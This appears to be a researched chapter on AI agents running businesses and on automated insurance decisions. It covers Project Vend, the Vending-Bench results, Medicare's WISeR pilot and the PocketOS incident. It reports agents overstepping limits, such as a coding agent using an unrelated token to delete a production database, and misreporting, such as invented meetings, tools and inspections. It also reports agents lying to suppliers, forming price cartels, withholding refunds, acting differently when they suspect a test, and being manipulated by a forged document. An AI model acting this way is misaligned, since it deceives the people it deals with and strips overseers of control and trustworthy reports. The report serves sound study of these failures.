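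The office's agent might also exceed its limit and agree to pay the cleaning company $10,300. Ordinary agency law often binds a principal to an agreement that a human agent made against private instructions, if the other party reasonably believed that the agent had the authority to make it. If courts treat software agents similarly, the office probably has to pay, because the cleaning company could not see the limit. The office would have a better argument if its agent had disclosed the limit, but doing so would have given away most of the bargaining range. A signed mandate has the same problem, unless it can prove that the agent may accept a particular price without revealing how much higher the agent could go.

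## Project Vend: an agent that ran a shop

Unlike a negotiation, which ends when the two sides agree or give up, a shop keeps running, and a bad purchase one week leaves less money for the next. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests the safety of AI systems, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius.

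### What Claudius decided and what people did for it

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions. These told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They included rough limits on order size but no minimum price or limit on discounts.

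Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers over Slack. Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

People did all the physical work and nearly everything that could bind the shop to another company. Claudius had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but the tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Claudius had wide authority over commercial choices, but its orders reached outside suppliers only through people who could have refused to place them.

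### How the first shop lost money

The shop's net value fell over the month, most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius quoted prices without researching them.

| What Claudius did | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost | Lacked information it could have found |
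| Answered an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, by promising to keep the request in mind | Misjudged a request |
| Told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up | Invented a fact |
| Kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out the free cans in the next fridge | Did not act on information it had |
| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Failed to learn from a loss |

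The discounts are the most instructive case because Claudius had all the information it needed. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off. When one employee objected that Anthropic staff made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced simpler pricing, but the change did not last. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and says learning and memory were also substantial problems.

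Claudius also invented events. On 31 March it referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees questioned this, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security staff, then recorded in its notes a meeting with them that never took place. Claudius used those notes as its memory, so an invented entry could later mislead it, as well as anyone who used the notes to reconstruct events.

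Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but it expected better prompts and tools to fix many of the failures.

### A newer model and a one-dollar Cybertruck

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) reports total sales of more than $14,000 to over 500 users, across six different AI models. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

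The worst episode involved Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the one in the first shop. The agent announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked for $50,000 of credit, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price out of the credit he was buying. The agent later estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. After someone questioned the finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders.

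In another case, people created Slack profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The Slack connection had shown the agent only users' names, so it could not tell the impostors from the real employee. No laptop was sold at that price, because a person still had to make the final purchase. A customer with an imaginary budget of $1 million also prompted an agent to write an email to MIT proposing to license the university's algorithms, but a person stopped it.

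Human review of purchases did not catch false statements to customers and colleagues. An agent running GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and when an employee expressed doubt, it supplied the tool's name and a list of parameters. An agent running a smaller OpenAI model summarised a monthly safety inspection that never happened, giving a date, findings and a link. Andon Labs found that agents usually made things up to satisfy whoever was asking. A fake inspection matters little for a vending machine, but a larger company might pass such a document to an insurer or a regulator before anyone noticed.

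### What the second phase changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report from December on the second phase, describes a shop that had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. It had also expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic had changed several things along the way:

- Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links and so collect money before ordering.
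- New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, with the job of setting targets and approving financial decisions. A third, Clothius, took over custom merchandise.

Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person before every purchase.

Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. They made quoted prices higher and delivery times longer, but also more realistic. The cost display directly addressed the tungsten losses. Clothius also helped, which Anthropic attributes to its role being clearly separate from Claudius's. Many of its products made a profit. The move to Sonnet 4 cannot have been enough by itself, since that model ran the Happy Hour.

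The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight of every nine requests for lenient treatment of a customer, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Refunds lose the shop more money than discounts because they return the whole price. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. They also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic tightened the prompts.

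It is hard to say how much each change contributed because Anthropic kept adjusting the system and ran no parallel shop without the changes. Employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement.

Some failures remained. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts in the United States. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

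Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. They also produced an official-looking document in which a board suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed the news on, Seymour Cash accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again. Seymour Cash had no reliable way to check who had the authority to suspend its power.

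### A store, a café and fifteen online businesses

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a larger shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, with human employees and an agent called Luna as manager. Luna runs on Claude models.

In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna had already issued repeated warnings, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. Like Claudius, which had returned to discounts more than a year earlier, Luna stated a sensible rule and then failed to apply it.

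The store has not been a commercial success. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also describes losses but says the staff are satisfied. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store other than marketing Andon Labs. If he is right, the losses are partly advertising spending, and they are weaker evidence of how well an agent can run a shop that depends on its sales.

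Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs signed the lease, so the company owes the rent whatever Mona does. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an upbeat account two weeks after the start, but that is too early to judge whether a café can cover its costs.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives agents still more freedom. They come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. In early December 2026 the site listed 15 businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes and one that sells translations. They had made 12 sales between them, and all 15 had lost money, for a combined loss of $2,742. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures may improve, but 10 of the 15 had not sold anything.

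### Vending-Bench, the simulated shop

Project Vend grew out of *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Compounding errors could explain this decline, and so could an agent losing track of its plans.

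Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the benchmark, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent searches for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, send different goods from those they promised or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs, and unsold stock does not count. In a variant called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

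Claude Opus 4.6 led with a score of $8,017 in early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 by September. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, about four times as much. The best models use their tools steadily all year and find good prices by haggling or switching suppliers.

*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a rival test, argues that a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The balance also shows little about how the agent treated other people, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports conduct alongside scores.

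| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
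| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

### Lies to suppliers, broken truces and unpaid refunds

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 lied by this definition when it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower figures were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the fake price.

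In July 2026 Andon Labs had Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete in the Arena, on a simulated tourist street. According to a Ukrainian account by Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, but Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the "management" and demanded a penalty. Every report to the management's address got the same reply, that it might or might not act, and it never acted.

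TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its runs. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters".

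The instructions probably explain part of this. They tell the agent that its bank balance will be the sole measure of its performance, and an employee told the same by a manager who ignored every complaint might also cut corners. But Astra earned the most without lying, so a high score does not require dishonesty. The comparison between Claude models is less encouraging. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and deceived no one, but made less money. An organisation that picks its agent by profit alone could easily end up with one that lies to suppliers.

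It is uncertain how far this conduct would carry over to a real business. Five days before Andon Labs published the Arena results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed, a Japanese site, attributes the discrepancy to different testing methods. It also reports that Petersson, responding to the objection that none of this matters in a simulation, said nobody has established that models can tell a test from real work as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

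An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also change its score. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. The model recalled the paper behind the test, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices. Its low rank may partly reflect caution about being in a test, so a company could not infer from it how the model would handle suppliers it believed to be real.

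### Would ordinary business controls have been enough?

Anthropic argues in defence of Claudius that a capable model failed because it lacked the routines any business has. A new human shopkeeper with no record of costs, no approval limits and a poor memory would lose money too. The second phase supports this argument, since checklists and a cost display helped the shop more than a chief executive did. A rule in the checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have stopped the Happy Hour.

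Controls that exist only as text for a model to follow have a weaker record. Claudius gave discounts after announcing that it would stop, Luna forgot its own attendance policy, and a forged document disabled Seymour Cash. Splitting a job between two agents also protects a company less when both run on the same model. No price check would have caught the onion contract, which fell through only because a colleague who happened to know the law was reading the channel. A large company has lawyers to check contracts, but someone has to decide in advance which of an agent's agreements they will see.

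The shop's customers make its results harder to apply elsewhere. They were employees of an AI company who tried to trick the agent several times a day, far more often than ordinary shoppers would, so its losses were probably larger than a normal shop's would be. But they let the shop cancel their orders, and Andon Labs absorbed mistakes that an independent supplier might have charged for. A retailer that accepted $493,000 of orders from strangers and then cancelled them could face claims from the buyers.

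Supervision was unusually close as well. With only seven machines, Andon Labs staff could read almost every customer conversation, and they used other language models to search the rest of the agents' output for misconduct. A chain with thousands of shops would have to rely mostly on automatic checks. It could still have a person approve purchases, the control that stopped the $5 MacBooks, if that person reviewed only large or unusual orders. The chain would have to set a threshold for review, and the $260 onion contract would probably have fallen below it.

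## Prior authorisation: automated decisions between insurers and hospitals

Prior authorisation means that an insurer must approve a treatment in advance before it will pay for it. Insurers use it to avoid paying for care that is useless, unsafe or fraudulent. Patients can still have a treatment that the insurer refuses to cover, but few can pay for an operation themselves, so a refusal often decides whether they have one. Automated decisions in American health care therefore affect patients, who chose neither the software nor the company that runs it, whereas Claudius's bad purchases mainly cost the companies that had set up the shop.

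Much of the dispute concerns Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. The government either pays clinics' bills through regional contractors, as in traditional Medicare, or pays private insurers to cover people, as in Medicare Advantage. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, compared with fewer than 400,000 in traditional Medicare. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

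### One request, from the patient's chart to an appeal

Suppose a retired woman in Texas has back pain and her doctor recommends a steroid injection near the spine. The clinic collects her scan, her notes and a record of earlier treatments because the insurer requires them. A language model can draft the covering letter. Doximity, an online network for American doctors, has offered a tool for this since 2023. The clinic then submits everything through a website, by fax or through an electronic interface.

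On the insurer's side, software checks whether the documents are complete and compares them with the criteria. It may approve the request by itself, or pass it to a nurse or doctor with a recommendation. If the insurer refuses, the woman's doctor can send more evidence, ask to speak to a reviewing doctor or appeal. Software can also draft the appeal, and start-ups such as Infinitus sell voice agents that phone insurers to check the status of a request.

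Few of the systems in this dispute are known to be AI agents.

| System | What it does | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, used by UnitedHealth | Predicts how many days of care a patient will need | No, it is a predictive model |
| PxDx, used by Cigna | Checks whether the diagnosis on a bill matches the procedure | No, it is a rule-based filter |
| Drafting tools at clinics | Write requests and appeals for a person to send | Not while a person does the sending |
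| Voice agents that phone insurers | Ask questions, react to the answers and record the outcome | Yes |
| Review software in Medicare's WISeR pilot | Can approve requests without a person | Unknown, since the companies have disclosed little about it |

A system's label matters less to the patient than which of its outputs take effect before anyone checks them. A simple prediction can end a patient's care if employees treat it as an instruction.

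### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The pilot requires advance approval, or a review before payment, for selected treatments in six states. It is expected to run until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

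The treatments include spinal steroid injections, several implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and skin substitutes for wounds. Some sources list 13 services and others 41, presumably because the longer lists split up broad categories. CMS looked for treatments that private insurers already review and tried to leave out care where a delay could endanger the patient. It also picked some because their approvals would be easy to automate.

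Technology companies do the reviews. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that CMS's pilots normally enrol health care providers, but this one enrols only the technology companies. A clinic can send its request to the company for its state or to Medicare's regional contractor, which forwards it. Prior authorisation is optional only in a limited sense, because if a clinic treats the patient first and then sends the bill, the company reviews the case before Medicare pays, which can take weeks or months.

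CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) lets software approve a request alone but requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. This is sensible because a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain, while a wrong approval costs Medicare money.

After a refusal, the clinic can resubmit as often as it likes and ask to speak with a reviewing clinician. It can also go ahead with the treatment, but it must first warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay. The regional contractor then denies the claim, and only that denial can be formally appealed.

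A refusal therefore involves a company that reviews the request, a contractor that denies the bill and an agency that wrote the rules. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, describes the contractor as approving or denying claims "based on the model participant's decision". But when Think Global Health asked the companies about refusals for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, those in Oklahoma and Texas referred the questions to CMS. The woman in Texas would have struggled to find anyone who accepted that the decision was theirs.

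### Paying the reviewer from avoided spending

CMS pays its regional contractors for what their reviews cost, so they gain nothing from either answer. It pays a WISeR company a share of the spending that its refusals prevent. Leaving aside later corrections, the payment for one refusal is

*P* = *s* × *v* × (1 − *d*) × *q*

where *s* is the company's share, *v* is the average past payment for such a claim, *d* is the proportion of these claims that Medicare used to deny anyway, and *q* is an adjustment for quality. Courthouse News quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, as putting the share at up to 20%. If a treatment costs $1,000 and Medicare already denied 3% of claims for it, a refusal earns the company at most $194. An approval earns nothing.

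Several safeguards reduce the reward for refusing too many requests. CMS takes back its payment for a refusal if the clinic treats the patient and wins an appeal. It pays only once for repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days, and it can hold a payment for up to a year after a resubmission. It also audits decisions, surveys clinics and patients, and can withhold payments or expel a company. CMS was also considering an exemption for clinics with an approval rate of at least 90%, which would give the companies fewer requests to review.

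The quality adjustment looks weaker than the rest. EFF sued CMS for records of the programme and found that a low quality score reduces payment by only 5% to 10%. If a company made 20% more refusals that nobody overturned, and its quality score dropped to the bottom as a result, its income would still rise by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Only the threat of withheld payments or expulsion would discourage the extra refusals.

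Clawing back money after an appeal doesn't address wrong refusals that nobody appeals. By Potter's figures, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. WISeR's free resubmissions should catch more mistakes than Medicare Advantage appeals do, but a company still keeps its fee for a wrong refusal if the clinic gives up.

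Private insurers have a larger incentive of the same kind, since they keep the whole $1,000. But they can lose dissatisfied members, while a patient in traditional Medicare can't choose another WISeR reviewer.

### The first ten months

Most of the early problems were administrative. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The letters became public in October through EFF's lawsuit.

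| State | Company | Problem raised by CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Had sent no decision letters to clinics or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Website a month late and still not working |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusal |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter among those released |
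| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter among those released |

The companies were supposed to answer requests within three days. Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its technical faults had not affected clinical reviews. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. Clinics in Ohio still complained in March of waiting weeks for an answer, even though automatic approval should have protected patients there.

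Even an approval might not lead to payment. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that doctors in Arizona had treatments approved by Zyter and were then denied payment because of a billing mismatch. Under WISeR, an approval is only a preliminary finding that Medicare will probably pay, and the contractor's own system still has to accept the claim.

An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The hospitals had also hired staff to handle the paperwork. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials defended prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. The complaints and small survey show that delays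 happened, but not how many patients they harmed.

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. A Washington Post analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) found that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. The comparison is unfair to WISeR in one respect, because CMS chose treatments it suspected were wasteful. Clinics new to the process may also have sent incomplete records.

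The best evidence so far on how care changed comes from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the pilot states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises their results for the first six months. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap was widest in the first three months. It may have narrowed because a backlog cleared or because doctors learned how to get requests approved.

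Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that the data included patients outside Medicare and that treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly. The effect on people in the pilot may therefore be larger than the measured effect. If half the injections in the data went to them and nobody else's care changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall for them.

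Neprash and Barnett cannot tell whether the missing care was wasteful. Their comparison also does not isolate the effect of AI, because any new approval requirement might have had a similar effect. When Medicare's contractors began requiring approval for five outpatient treatments, including eyelid surgery and botulinum injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. A fall in use does not necessarily mean harm, since an evaluation of an earlier approval programme for ambulance rides found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

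Changes in spending will be harder to interpret than changes in use. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that a nationwide price change, which CMS expected to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%, took effect on the same day as the pilot.

Congress has so far left WISeR running. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's attempt to cut off the pilot's funding stalled. The current stopgap spending law expires on 11 December 2026. If the pilot survives, it could expand. A 2025 planning document mentions cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, and a lost letter would matter much more for these than for treatment of an arthritic knee.

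### nH Predict and Cigna's bulk refusals

The argument over automated refusals predates WISeR. In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for his care for almost a year, until he died. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that his family and another family sued in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth.

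nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. The families allege that the estimate overrode doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed and that about 0.2% of patients appealed. People often misread the first figure as nH Predict's "error rate". If both figures are right, two of every 1,000 refusals were appealed and roughly 1.8 were reversed. The other 998, which were not appealed, could have been right or wrong, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

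The judge dismissed several claims under state law, but let the families argue breach of contract because UnitedHealthcare had promised in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict was designed and used, the savings it expected, employees' incentives and the work of its internal AI review board. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool.

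No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions. The case is still a proposed class action. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the families until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar suit.

Cigna's system, PxDx, was simpler. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica reported that it flagged bills on which the diagnosis did not match an accepted reason for the test or procedure. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive tests and does not deny anyone care because it is used after treatment. This timing makes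 it claims review rather than prior authorisation, though a patient may still receive the bill. Cigna was still fighting a lawsuit over PxDx in September 2026.

### When a clinician's review is real

Cigna's doctors had formal authority over every claim they signed, but nobody can exercise that authority in 1.2 seconds. Time is the easiest condition to check, and WISeR would need few clinicians to meet it. At Cigna's reported pace, one person could sign all 20,000 refusals from those first three months in under seven hours. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or seven people working full time over the three months.

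A reviewer also needs the patient's records, the reason for the software's recommendation, and enough knowledge of the field to judge both. CMS gives the example of a board-certified orthopaedic surgeon reviewing a resubmitted request for knee surgery. This is better than a general requirement for "a clinician", but a surgeon who sees only a summary and a suggested answer still relies on the person or software that wrote the summary.

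It is harder for outsiders to tell whether employees are free to disagree with the algorithm. According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Applied to a single 20-day stay, the target would allow a difference of less than five hours. Employees under such a target might read every file carefully and still have no practical power to override the prediction.

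Even reviewers without a target tend to follow automated advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

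Explanations may not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, also from 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without help and fell by about 11 percentage points with help from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this drop.

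Good advice still helps more often than it hurts. When Kate Goddard and colleagues gave 26 British family doctors computer advice on prescriptions, the doctors switched from a wrong choice to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. All three experiments concern diagnosis or treatment, where a doctor wants the right answer for a patient. Reviewers whose employer profits from refusals might more readily follow a wrong recommendation to refuse, but comparable measurements of insurance reviewers are scarce.

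CMS could get such measurements by mixing in unannounced test cases where the software's recommendation is known to be wrong, then counting how many the reviewers catch. The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is a cruder measure. If clinicians account for the rise in Texas from 62% to 84%, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first, so they were not simply confirming refusals. The rise would be weaker evidence of independent review if the clinics had only sent in missing documents. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a growing number of state laws push insurers to show that AI complements human judgement. Figures like these would be better evidence of that than a reviewer's signature.

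### Faster approvals and cheaper appeals

The case for automation is strongest for requests that plainly meet the criteria. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, which campaigns against excessive prior authorisation, doctors reported that the process took 13 hours of their and their staff's time per doctor each week. CMS cites a pilot at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts in which software processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, and a McKinsey estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work. The insurer and the consultancy both have reasons to be optimistic, but an instant approval that would otherwise have taken a week clearly benefits the patient and frees clinicians for the doubtful cases.

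The Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule, which CMS issued in January 2024, is meant to replace much of the faxing and retyping. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), the related children's programme and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, but not employers' plans. Its requirements for prior authorisation leave out drugs. Since 1 January 2026, most of these insurers have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, and all of them must give a specific reason for a refusal. They had to publish their first yearly figures by 31 March 2026. The electronic interfaces required by the rule are generally due by 1 January 2027, and CMS also requires the WISeR companies to support the applicable parts of the rule.

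The clinic's record system can use such an interface to check in the insurer's system whether a treatment needs approval and which documents the clinic must send. It then submits the request and receives an approval, a refusal with a reason or a request for more information. Ordinary software can do all of this. An agent becomes useful when someone would otherwise have to search free-text notes for evidence or write an argument.

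Once both sides can do this with little effort, the number of appeals may rise sharply. Most refusals currently go unchallenged because appealing takes effort. If clinics had appealed all 3.2 million refusals that Medicare Advantage plans issued in 2023, instead of 12% of them, insurers would have had more than eight times as many appeals to answer. Refusals that would be overturned on appeal would no longer save insurers money, so insurers might issue fewer of them.

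A clinic's software could learn which phrases win approval and put them in every letter, whether or not the chart supports them. Insurers would then trust letters less and demand more records. Because WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions, a program could also keep sending the same request with small changes until one version passed.

A large number of appeals would also put pressure on the human reviewers, because software can approve a request by itself but a clinician has to take responsibility for each denial. At half an hour each, 3.2 million appeals would take 1.6 million hours a year, or the work of roughly 900 full-time clinicians across all the private Medicare plans. The industry could afford that, but an insurer could save most of the money by letting reviewers spend much less time on each appeal.

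Patients should also gain a little more control. By the same 2027 deadline, insurers must let them see the status of a request and the reason for any refusal through an app of their choice. A patient could give that reason to a drafting tool such as Fight Health Insurance, which a software engineer built to help people write their own appeals. She would not have to wait for the clinic to decide whether her case was worth appealing.

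## PocketOS: an agent deletes a database held by another company

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's main database without being asked to delete anything. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The database was on servers belonging to Railway, a cloud hosting company, so PocketOS could not restore it by itself. For about two days, three months of its customers' bookings seemed to be lost.

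### From a failed login to a deleted disk

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder posted the main account of what it did on X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, events went like this:

1. The agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match.
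2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the rented disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked for this.
3. It needed an access token to do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a one-line request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID.
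5. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the production volume, the one that customers depended on, without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

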